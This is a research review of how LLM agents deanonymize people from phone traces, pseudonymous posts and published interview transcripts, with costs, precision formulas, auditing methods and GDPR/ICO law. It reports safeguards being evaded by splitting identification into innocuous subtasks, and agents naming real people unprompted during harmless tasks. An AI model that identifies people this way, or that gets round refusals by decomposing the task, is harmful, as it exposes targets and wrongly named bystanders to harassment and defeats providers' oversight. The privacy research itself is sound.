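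Even this comparison favors the agent, because the simulated positions clustered around the exact address, whereas a driver in Krumm's test might have parked down the street. The agent could also search the whole web and Swiss public registers, which are much better sources than an incomplete directory from 2007. The researchers did not run a simpler program on the same traces, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the agent.

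### Apartment buildings and registers

Twenty-two of the 43 volunteers lived in buildings with more than one household. A phone's coordinates can identify such a building but not the floor or the flat. If Hazel's building has 25 residents, an intruder who knows its address and picks a resident at random has a 4% chance of choosing her.

Her workplace could single her out. If 1 in 1,000 Londoners works at her office and her neighbours are typical, the chance that any of the other 24 residents works there too is only about 2%. But to make this comparison, the intruder needs a list of residents and some record of who works at the office.

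The Swiss agent checked a federal register that records how many homes each building contains. For a single-family house, it could then name one person. For a small apartment building, it normally identified only the household unless the other evidence was unusually strong, and for a large block it could give up. This rule made false names less likely, but it also contributed to the agent rejecting a correct one.

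Thees and colleagues found that people who appeared in a residential register were easier to identify, because the register supplied their names. Someone can be in a register without ever having posted anything, so staying off social media is only a partial defence. Countries differ in which registers they open to the public, and the same agent might do much worse where residents' names are harder to look up.

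### How the odds and the price change with a larger file

The record of 18 correct names out of 19 would not necessarily hold in a file where fewer people are identifiable. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, give a formula for precision, the share of the names given that are right:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)N).

Here π is the share of people who can be identified. T is the share of those people that the system names correctly, M is the share of them that it names wrongly, and N is the share of everyone else that it names anyway. In the Swiss test, π was 25/43, T was 18/25, M was 0 and N was 1/18, which gives 95%.

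If only 5% of the people in a file were identifiable and the other rates stayed the same, precision would fall to 41%. Most of the names would then be wrong, and the people wrongly named might suffer harassment intended for someone else. But the estimate of N is based on a single error. If the true rate were 1%, precision would be 79%.

The price also matters more for a large file. Journalists have examined a broker's file that covered 12 million American phones. At $2.24 each, running the Swiss agent on all of them would cost about $27 million. Statisticians call this kind of protection de facto anonymity, meaning that identification is possible but costs too much to be likely. It still protects most people in such a file, but it will not deter someone who wants to identify the owner of one particular phone, because running the agent once costs only $2.24.

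Three weeks of phone positions reveal far more than most data that people consider harmless. They show where the phone is at night to within metres, whereas a week of posts usually reveals only the metropolitan area. Hazel's complaint about the train gives an intruder far less to start from. The attacks on privacy zones showed that a set of runs with only the last 200 metres hidden comes much closer to the precision of phone positions.

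### From pseudonymous posts to names

Biographical details in a person's writing can identify them, just as an address can. Lermen and colleagues tested this mainly on people whose identities they already knew, such as 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each person's posts and removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to identify the person, at a cost of $1 to $4 per attempt.

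In the table, recall is the share of all the people in a test that the agent named correctly.

| People | Named correctly | Named wrongly | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 338 Hacker News users | 226 | 25 | 67% | 90% |
| 25 academics on Reddit | 13 | 5 | 52% | 72% |
| 36 people discussing careers on Reddit | 9 | 1 | 25% | 90% |
| 33 scientists interviewed by Anthropic | 9 | 2 | 27% | 82% |

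People in the first three groups had made their real identities public, and may have written more freely than someone who wants to stay anonymous. The researchers say the edited Hacker News profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. The people discussing careers were harder to find because many wrote about software work in general terms, without mentioning an employer or project. How easily someone can be identified seems to depend at least as much on what they write as on which agent is used.

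The researchers also tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News, without web search. One model summarised what each account revealed, a numerical comparison produced a shortlist, and stronger models chose the best match or none. At 90% precision, this method found about 55% of the accounts. An older method that compared lists of attributes, such as employers and programming languages, found 0.1%.

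Adding more candidates reduced the success rate only slowly. For a pool of N accounts, recall at 90% precision was roughly

98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀ N per cent,

so a pool ten times as large cost about nine percentage points. The formula gives 45% for a million accounts, but that extends the line well beyond the data.

In another test, Lermen and colleagues used only what 9,781 Reddit users had said about films. They tried to match each person's comments in one large film forum to the same person's comments in smaller ones. People who had mentioned more films in both places were easier to match. At 90% precision, the researchers matched 3% of those who had mentioned just one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

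Agents have a smaller advantage when the data are already in a neat table. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a set of film ratings that Netflix had released without names. In the setting with the least information, agents recovered 79% of identities, compared with 56% for an older matching method.

One claim by Lermen and colleagues is stronger than their data support. They report that even if only 1 account in 10,000 had a match, their method could still find 9% of those matches at 90% precision. They tested it on 5,000 accounts that had no match. When matches are that rare, a single false match among the 5,000 would bring precision well below 90%, so the method must have made none. But zero errors in 5,000 attempts is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1 in 1,700. At that rate, fewer than 2% of the matches it returned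 would be correct.

### Interviews that Anthropic published without names

The 33 scientists in the table had spoken to an automated interviewer about how they used AI. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 such interviews with professionals, 125 of them scientists, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found that 24 of the scientists had described published work. An agent searched for matching publications, and Li judged that it had found the right one for six of the 24. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

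A publication can have many authors, so finding it doesn't always identify the speaker. Some of the six matches were dissertations, which have only one author. The agent was equally confident about a seventh match, but Li rejected it because the project described in the interview was probably still under review. That scientist may become identifiable when the paper is published, even though the interview won't have changed.

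In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) later examined all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches (3.4%). In nearly every case, they counted a name only if an agent had returned it in at least three of four separate runs. This removes names that came up by chance, but an agent can make the same mistake three times. Anthropic has not published the participants' identities, so none of these matches, including the nine in the table, has been confirmed.

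Anthropic told Li that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and had been advised not to share identifying details if they wanted to remain anonymous. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the automated interviewer had assured people in the general workforce group that their answers "won't be personally attributed to you". The advice also depends on people knowing which details identify them, which the experiment on rewriting comments makes doubtful.

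### What web search adds

To measure success against known answers, Wen and Li had a model write 822 artificial interviews, and reviewers removed direct identifiers. Each interview drew on public facts about a real person who had answered questions on the Reddit forum r/IAmA, where people discuss their jobs and experiences under their own names. In a separate check, people could not tell these interviews from Anthropic's real ones.

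The researchers tested 15 combinations of models and settings. The five best, all of which could search the web, named 47% to 48% of the interviewees. Without search, three open-weights models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash) still named 15% to 28%. They must have relied on what they had learned in training.

That share would probably be much lower for ordinary people. Journalists, film-makers, company heads and professors make up about half of the sample, and many have a public record that a model could have learned. Hazel has probably left too little online for a model to have learned about her, so an intruder would depend more on search. The type of public record also matters. On average, the systems confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors, perhaps because a professor's publications often point to one person, while a film's credits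 list dozens.

Search helped mainly by bringing up the right name. When that name appeared in the results, the systems chose it 91% of the time. Even the best system retrieved it for only 53% of the interviews, so finding the relevant page was harder than recognising it.

The systems' confidence ratings also often indicated which names were correct. For six of the stronger systems, 18% to 45% of all suggested names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those rated high or very high confidence. This weakens Krumm's point that an intruder may be unable to pick out the correct names, though not every model's ratings were reliable. Only 44% of the names that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rated high confidence were correct, compared with 97% of those it rated very high.

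Wen and Li then tested several protections on 143 interviews, each of which at least one system had already solved.

| Protection | Average share named correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Names, places and similar items masked | 62% |
| Masked and paraphrased | 46% |
| Passages removed that resembled those useful in earlier attacks | 35% |
| True details replaced with plausible false ones | 34% |
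| Model told not to identify anyone | 22% |

Averaging results across models understates the risk, because an intruder can try several. After masking, 85% of the people were still named by at least one of the 12 systems in this comparison. False details worked better, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and named the right person anyway. False details also change what the interviewee said, which could make the transcript useless for research.

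### Linking accounts to each other

An intruder who can link several accounts to one person has more details to work with, and if one account carries a real name, the others are no longer anonymous. Anthropic tested this step with simulated posts from two fictional protest movements, one in Mexico City and one in Kolkata. Across 200 tasks, models had to work out which invented accounts on WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook belonged to the same person and sort people into groups, such as targets of an investigation and their close associates.

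Anthropic scored the answers by F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A system that finds 60% of the true links and is correct on 90% of the links it proposes scores 0.72. Claude Mythos Preview did best at linking accounts. Kimi K3 roughly matched the leading models on the easy and medium tasks but did worse than them on the hard ones, where the invented people were more careful and the posts contained more irrelevant material.

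A typical task contained about 37,000 words. Anthropic estimates that an analyst would need two and a half hours just to read them, while Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to produce a full assessment. The invented posts were repetitive and sometimes unnatural, so the test is better evidence of how the models compare than of how often they would succeed with real accounts.

### What model providers can block

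A company that runs a model on its own servers can train it to refuse requests to identify people, use separate classifiers to flag or block such requests, and ban users. Simply telling a model in writing not to identify anyone has mixed results. When Wen and Li tried this, GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting went from naming 95% of the people to naming none, but Llama 4 Maverick, an older open-weights model, got slightly better at naming them.

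An answer that withholds the name can still help identify the person. In 37% of these cases, the correct name had appeared in the model's search results. In 58%, the answer still gave distinguishing details about the person, such as their occupation or employer, which might be enough for an intruder to finish the search by hand. Whoever sets up the model writes the instruction, so an intruder could leave it out.

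Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can reliably block identification, because it can be split into everyday tasks with legitimate uses, such as summarising someone's posts, searching the web and ranking possible matches. Li got past existing safeguards by splitting the task in this way. Ko and colleagues found that agents sometimes linked clues to a real person during a harmless task without being asked, which leaves no suspicious request to detect.

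Intruders may not need to disguise what they are doing. Wen and Li found 43 matches in Anthropic's real interviews, 42 of them by openly asking a model to identify the speaker. Dividing the task into harmless-looking steps produced 27 matches, 26 of which also turned up when they asked openly.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a commercial surveillance operation that gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each author's location, demographic group and political leanings. Another user, who was building tools for surveillance inside Iran, made ten openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine. The safeguards worked less consistently when this user divided the work into smaller tasks.

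Anthropic accepts that classifiers will be imperfect, because the same skills have harmless uses, but argues that introducing and then improving them is better than doing nothing. The new classifiers it describes are for weapons and explosives. It reports responding to surveillance by banning accounts and adding ways to detect similar behaviour. Its argument could apply equally to identifying people, but it is unknown how many attempts such measures would stop.

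The argument is stronger for intruders who work on a large scale. Suppose a provider's checks detect only 10% of attempts to identify someone. A person with one target, such as Hazel's former partner, will usually escape notice, but a person with 50 targets has a 99% chance of triggering at least one alert, if the checks are independent. The provider can then review the account's earlier sessions and may see that the small tasks were parts of a larger one.

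None of this works when the intruder runs an open-weights model on their own computer, because no provider can see the requests. Two of the five best systems in the test with artificial interviews used open-weights models. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a phone surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished platform ran on local models and the ban did not affect it.

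Websites that hold the data can limit access no matter which model an intruder uses. Lermen and colleagues suggest restricting bulk downloads and automated copying of users' posts. Some of the public directories that the Swiss agent searched already restrict automated access, but Thees and colleagues ran too few searches to learn how much that would hinder a larger operation. These limits, too, slow down someone who wants thousands of names much more than someone who wants a single name.

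## Where disclosure control predicts the results and where it does not apply

The experiments confirm three of the five predictions drawn from disclosure control and partly confirm the other two. The theory is good at predicting what makes a trace more or less revealing, but Hazel can't use it to calculate her own risk. The calculations require a custodian, a list of quasi-identifiers and a count of candidates, and she has none of these.

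### The five predictions

The evidence partly confirms the first prediction, that each extra detail helps, but by less than the one before. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (Huang, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that matched blog posts to authors by comparing them with other posts by the same people. The program picked the right author 8.7% of the time with one other post per author, 14.3% with three and 20.9% with ten. The first two extra posts added an average of 2.8 percentage points each, and the next seven added less than one point each. But this test was of authorship, and nobody seems to have measured how the distance error in a general-purpose model's location guesses changes as it reads more posts by one person.

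The results match the second prediction, that a success rate means little unless it is compared with a base-rate guess. One network scored 72.8% at placing New York runs in the right district, when a base-rate guess would have scored 72.2%.

The third prediction, that risk depends on auxiliary information, also holds, at least for identification. Huang and colleagues matched anonymised court judgments to case records. For the same judgments, the first guess was right 5% of the time when the records held only basic metadata and 97% of the time when they held keywords. The evidence for location is weaker, since the models that searched the web more often did not always locate people's homes more accurately.

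The evidence partly supports the fourth prediction, that privacy would improve only slowly as a trace was made coarser. Masking names and places in interviews reduced the share of people whom models named from 75% to 62%, a drop of only 13 percentage points. But removing one object from a photograph often hid the city. The prediction seems to hold for traces with many weak clues and to fail for those with one or two strong ones.

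The fifth prediction, that a minority of people carry most of the risk, holds. The best model placed 24% of photographs within a kilometre but missed by at least 37 kilometres on half of all the photographs.

Most of the predictions also follow from Bayes' rule alone, so these results support disclosure control less strongly than they appear to. The predictions are also not numerical, so the theory could not have predicted that models would miss people's homes by 20 kilometres rather than 200.

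### No custodian and no list of clues

A statistical office sees every record before releasing any, so it can count how many people share a combination of details and blur the rare ones. Hazel can't see what all other Londoners post, so she can't tell which of her details are rare. Friends and race organisers also publish facts about her that she doesn't control.

Companies and software tools can do part of the custodian's job. A fitness company could round distances by default, and a rewriting tool could check each new post against the rest of an account. But the company best placed to protect Hazel could also be an intruder. Privacy International warns that social media platforms might infer locations from users' photographs and make money from them.

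Even a willing custodian would struggle to list the quasi-identifiers in a post, because a detail as unexpected as a walrus could be a clue. Such a list can also miss a lot in court judgments. Huang and colleagues' program matched 97% of judgments to the right record, and it still matched 87% when they used a version that also hid the quasi-identifiers. The records contained keywords from the cases, so a real intruder would probably find matching harder.

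The theory can be adapted by replacing the list with an attack. One model searches for clues and another removes them, as in systems that rewrite posts and edit photographs. This protects people only from clues that the first model detects.

### Unknown candidates and growing knowledge

Disclosure control measures risk by F, the number of people who share a combination of details. A census can show roughly how many 34-year-old women in Lewisham commute by rail, but no table gives the number who recently took a nephew to see a walrus. An auditor could estimate how common such remarks are from a large collection of posts, or choose a fixed pool of candidates and measure how far an attack narrows it. The result of the second method depends on the pool. Linking a post to one of 40 people in Hazel's office is much easier than linking it to one of nine million Londoners, so Huang and colleagues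 recommend that auditors report results for several pools.

A custodian's disclosure scenarios also assume that auxiliary information is in files that someone can inspect. Much of a model's knowledge is in its parameters, which a custodian cannot read like an electoral roll. Some models named people in artificial interviews without searching for anything. Slokom, Slokom and Kante (2026) make a related point in *LLM-as-a-Discriminator* about synthetic data, which statistical models generate to stand in for real records. They note that k-anonymity and similar measures date from a time when custodians masked or altered real records instead. Custodians can adapt by treating the model itself as the outside file and testing what it can do with the data. This works for models they can run, but not for those that a laboratory keeps private or hasn't built yet.

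The risk from future models is the hardest to control. The same dashcam images were far easier to locate with the successor to Gemini 2.5 Flash than with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself. A custodian can reassess a file before the next release, and Hazel can delete an old post, but neither can recall the copies other people already have. Differential privacy is an exception because its limit on disclosure holds whatever an intruder learns later, but it can't protect a post that is meant to tell people something about its author.

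### A set of candidates with a guarantee

Conformal privacy auditing, which Huang and colleagues proposed in September 2026, is a serious attempt to fill several of these gaps. It needs no list of quasi-identifiers and no population table. The auditor chooses a particular intruder (a model or search program), its auxiliary information and a pool of candidates, then measures how many candidates remain after the attack.

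The auditor starts with n documents whose true authors or subjects are known. For each one, the intruder program gives every candidate a probability. The document's score is the total probability of all the candidates that the program considers at least as likely as the right one, including the right one. A low score means that the program ranked the right person near the top with few serious rivals. The auditor sorts the n scores and takes as a threshold the one in position

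⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the error rate the auditor will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new document, the auditor works out each candidate's score as if that candidate were the right one, and keeps all those at or below the threshold.

Huang and colleagues tested the method only on identities, but it works with any ranked list, so it could also be used on boroughs. Suppose an auditor has posts from 99 Londoners with known homes and accepts an error rate of 10%. The threshold is the 90th smallest score, say 0.85. A model then reads Hazel's posts and produces these probabilities, with zero for every other borough:

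| Borough | Probability | Score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewisham | 0.40 | 0.40 | yes |
| Southwark | 0.25 | 0.65 | yes |
| Greenwich | 0.15 | 0.80 | yes |
| Bromley | 0.12 | 0.92 | no |
| Croydon | 0.08 | 1.00 | no |

The audit reports three possible boroughs, and a set made this way has at least a 90% chance of including the right one. This does not depend on the model's probabilities being accurate. If Hazel is typical of the same group as the other 99, her score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

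### How the set compares with k

Huang and colleagues describe the conformal set as a single-document counterpart of the group of k records in k-anonymity. The size of each is the number of candidates an intruder still has to choose among. But k-anonymity also limits the success rate of the intruder's best guess to 1/k, and the conformal set does not. In the example, the set contains three boroughs, but the model gives Lewisham a 40% probability, more than the one-third limit that k-anonymity would set.

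The gap is very large in the published tests. The last column of this table shows the highest success rate that k-anonymity would allow for a group the size of the typical set. All the sets have a target error rate of 5%.

| Documents | Candidates | Median set size | First guess right | 1/k for that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court judgments, keyword records | 1,268 | 1 | 97% | 100% |
| Same, quasi-identifiers hidden | 1,268 | 4 | 87% | 25% |
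| Biographies | 1,000 | 264 | 36% | 0.4% |
| Biographies, with clues extracted by Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 | 189 | 42% | 0.5% |
| Descriptions of fictional people | about 400 | 169.5 | 50% | 0.6% |

The program's first guess was right for more than a third of the biographies, even though the typical set held 264 of the 1,000 candidates. A large set therefore does not mean that a biography is safe. The sets have to be large because the right person is sometimes far down the program's ranking, and the method must include that person 95% of the time. The method also seems to give easy biographies almost as large a set as hard ones. Given the typical set size and the threshold of 0.277 for the biographies, the program must have given most candidates nearly equal probabilities.

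Huang and colleagues warn that one divided by the set size is not a probability of identification, but they suggest that a custodian could withhold documents whose sets are smaller than some minimum k. With a minimum of 100, that rule would release most of the biographies. A custodian should treat a small set as a warning, but should not release a document just because its set is large. The custodian should also check the rate of correct first guesses.

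The size of the candidate set also depends on the confidence level the auditor chooses. For the judgments with hidden quasi-identifiers, the median set had 19 candidates at 99% confidence, four at 95% and one at 90%. The guarantee is also an average, so a method that is right for 90% of Londoners could still miss most people in one outer borough.

The coverage guarantee also no longer holds when the intruder differs from the one used for calibration. Huang and colleagues calibrated on an intruder with ten posts per author, then tested one with a single post per author. The sets included the right author 83.5% of the time instead of 95%. In another test, they shortened the list to 50 candidates to save computing time. The right person was missing from 16% of the shortened lists, and calibration could not restore them. If an auditor knows that a person lives in London, they can avoid this problem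 by listing every borough, so the method may suit locations better than names.

### Whether a correct guess is a disclosure

Suppose a model reads Hazel's posts and correctly infers that she lives in Lewisham. One can argue that nobody has disclosed anything, because Hazel wrote the posts herself and no confidential file leaked. The model combined her public remarks with general knowledge of London, and statistical offices have never tried to stop people from using general knowledge. If every correct inference were a disclosure, it would also be a disclosure when a stranger worked out where she was from by her accent.

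People who disagree point to the effect on her. A former partner can act on the name of her borough whether it came from a stolen file or was inferred. Mireshghallah and Li count such inference as a type of privacy incident, separate from a model repeating its training data.

A guess counts as population inference only if it would be just as good without the person's own data, and this definition settles much of this dispute. In Anthropic's test, the models did far better than the base-rate guess only because they had read what each person wrote, so their correct answers are attribute disclosure. In Dwork's example, the insurer's conclusion about Mary, a smoker, did not depend on her data in that way.

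Responsibility is harder to assign. The company that trained the model disclosed nothing about Hazel, and she released the posts without knowing what they revealed. The person who asked the question is most clearly at fault, but disclosure control offers little guidance on intruders beyond the advice that custodians should expect them.

### A new risk or a cheaper old one

People had already done almost everything that models do in these experiments. Sweeney found Weld's record with a twenty-dollar voter list, and human labellers worked out where Reddit users lived. If models only do the same work for less, the old protections should still apply, because a less detailed trace gives any intruder less information. The theory would need only new estimates of how much money and skill an intruder needs.

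However, the cost of hiring an investigator used to limit who was at risk of being located. Mireshghallah and Li argue that models give surveillance skills to people who never had them. They describe a craze in April 2025 for uploading photographs of dimly lit bars and random street corners to ChatGPT to see whether it could name the place. Nobody would have paid an investigator to do this. A model can also draw on knowledge of more places than any one investigator has. Few people, for example, would recognise both Melbourne's traffic rules and Porto's paving.

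Whether models create a new risk or add to an existing one probably depends on the person. A politician, or someone whose former partner is skilled and determined, was already at risk, and models make locating them cheaper. For most other people, cheap tools create a risk where there was practically none, because it was very unlikely that anyone would make the effort without them. The published evidence for this covers what models can do and at what price. No study seems to count how many people intruders have actually located with models, so the size of the increase is unknown.

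### Confident wrong guesses

Disclosure control usually treats an intruder's mistakes as protection. If five people fit a record, a guess at whose it is will be wrong four times out of five, and the data custodian considers that a good result. This calculation leaves out the harm to the people wrongly identified.

Models may increase that harm by sounding certain. Slokom and colleagues asked two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to distinguish real data tables from artificial ones. The models' average stated confidence was between 82% and 99%, whether or not they were right. That was a different task, and the models were small and older. Several newer systems gave much more reliable confidence ratings when they named interviewees. But an intruder who doesn't know whether his system's ratings are reliable may believe a false answer.

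The Swiss agent named one wrong person out of 19. At that rate, someone who acted on 1,000 names would act against about 50 wrong people. In another case, Thees and colleagues found that the agent had picked the wrong household because it had inferred the wrong house number from the phone positions. An angry visitor is just as frightening to a resident who has nothing to do with the posts.

Replacing true details with false ones made interviewees harder to name, but it could put someone else at risk, because an invented employer or town may happen to describe another real person. Deleting a detail or making it vaguer is less likely to cause this problem.

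### What identification has to cost

De facto anonymity, the protection that comes from the cost of identifying people, is an implicit foundation of disclosure control, according to Thees and colleagues. If a correct name is worth V to an intruder, each attempt costs C and an attempt succeeds with probability p, then trying makes sense only when

pV > C, or V > C/p.

Suppose a human investigator charges $200 per target and succeeds as often as the Swiss agent, 42% of the time. An attempt then pays only if a correct name is worth more than about $478. At the agent's price of $2.24, that threshold falls to $5.35. The $200 is invented, because the researchers did not run a human comparison, but the threshold falls whenever the agent costs less than the investigator. Anyone whose name is worth $50 to somebody is no longer protected by the investigator's higher price, although their data are the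 same as before.

Thees and colleagues expect the cost of an attack to fall further as open-weights models become able to do more of the work on ordinary computers. Future agents might also email or telephone people to confirm a guess. The researchers advise custodians to rely on methods with formal guarantees instead of on the cost of an attack. This is sound advice for published counts, but strong differential privacy would remove most of what makes detailed traces of individuals useful, so custodians may have to restrict access to them instead.

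### Testing with an intruder

Before releasing data, a custodian can also have someone try to identify people in it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recommends a "motivated intruder" test as a starting point. According to SCL's *ICO publishes anonymisation guidance*, the test assesses whether a determined person with access to resources could identify individuals from the data.

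The Swiss experiment was in effect a test of this kind, with an agent as the intruder. Thees and colleagues stored the volunteers' true details where the agent could not reach them. They tuned the agent on six separate traces and changed nothing once the real test began. But they ran each case only once, so they don't know how much the results would vary between attempts.

A test in which nobody succeeds is weaker evidence than it sounds. If an intruder fails with all n people in a random sample, the true rate of identification could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

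1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 43 people this is about 7%. Huang and colleagues cite a 9% threshold from guidelines by Ontario's privacy commissioner. To show that the risk is below 9%, a custodian would need 32 attempts with no successes.

The result also applies only to the kind of intruder tested. Someone with an agent in 2026 can do far more than someone with a search engine in 2020, though both are determined people with access to resources. A file that passed the earlier test may fail the later one, so custodians should repeat the test as models improve. Falling costs help custodians as well as intruders, since 32 attempts at the Swiss agent's price would cost about $72.

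### The "reasonably likely" standard

European law similarly considers the cost of identifying someone. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, covers information about an identified or identifiable person but not anonymous data. Under Recital 26, which also appears in the UK version, whoever assesses the data must consider every means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, whether by the organisation that holds the data or by another person. The relevant factors include cost, time, current technology and how technology is developing.

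The ICO's guidance *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* excludes purely hypothetical chances of identification. But it treats a method as more likely to be used as it becomes more feasible and cost-effective. A file can therefore change from anonymous to personal data because an agent became cheaper, even if nobody has edited the file.

The ICO's idea of identification is also broader than identity disclosure. A person can be identifiable without being named if someone can tell them apart from others and act on the difference. Wrong inferences can also be personal data. In the ICO's example, someone infers from the £500,000 price of a house that its owner earns about £100,000 a year. That figure is personal data even if the owner's income is different. By the same reasoning, a false claim that Hazel lives in Croydon would be personal data about her.

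The regulator adopted this guidance on 28 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office adopted guidance on anonymisation techniques for data protection*. It put the guidance under review after the UK passed its Data (Use and Access) Act that June. It also consulted on separate guidance about anonymisation for research from August to October 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO launches consultation on draft guidance regarding anonymisation and pseudonymisation* (2026).

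### The same data in different hands

The leading recent EU case arose from the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, invited comments from former shareholders and creditors. It then passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte, with pseudonyms in place of names. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) summarises the EU Court of Justice's ruling of 4 September 2025. Strictly, the case concerned the parallel law for EU institutions rather than the GDPR.

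The Court of Justice of the EU held that pseudonymised data may not be personal data in the hands of a recipient who can't identify the people behind them. The organisation that collected the data must still judge its duty to inform those people by whether it could identify them itself at the time of collection. The Court also held that a personal opinion is necessarily linked to the person who expresses it. This seems to cover Hazel's complaint about the train, provided someone can identify her.

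Under the ruling, whether data is personal depends partly on the intruder's tools. The same file could be anonymous for a firm that keeps it on a closed system and personal for one that gives it to an agent with web access. According to Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers*, enforceable bans on identifying people can reduce the reasonable likelihood of identification, but unenforced standard clauses have little effect. The firm also advises organisations to reassess their data as capabilities change. A contract can't protect a public post or an open data file, because anyone can use it without signing anything.

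In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a version of this approach to the GDPR. Under the wording quoted by the National Law Review, information would not count as personal data for any entity that can't identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that EU data protection authorities objected, saying the law should define what personal data is rather than what it isn't.

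The member states rejected the change and agreed to keep the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their position on 21 October 2026. An earlier draft, described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), would move part of Recital 26 into the binding text and require the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, to give an opinion on when pseudonyms prevent identification. The October position also includes wording on when someone is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position at that point, so negotiations with the Council could not begin.

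Falling costs matter under either version, because both depend on which means are reasonably likely to be used. Thees and colleagues argue that cheap agents strengthen the case for treating location traces as personal data, even when brokers sell them as anonymous. Their results support this for precise phone positions in a country with good public registers. They give much less support for extending the argument to a single elevation profile, because no published attack has linked one to a name.
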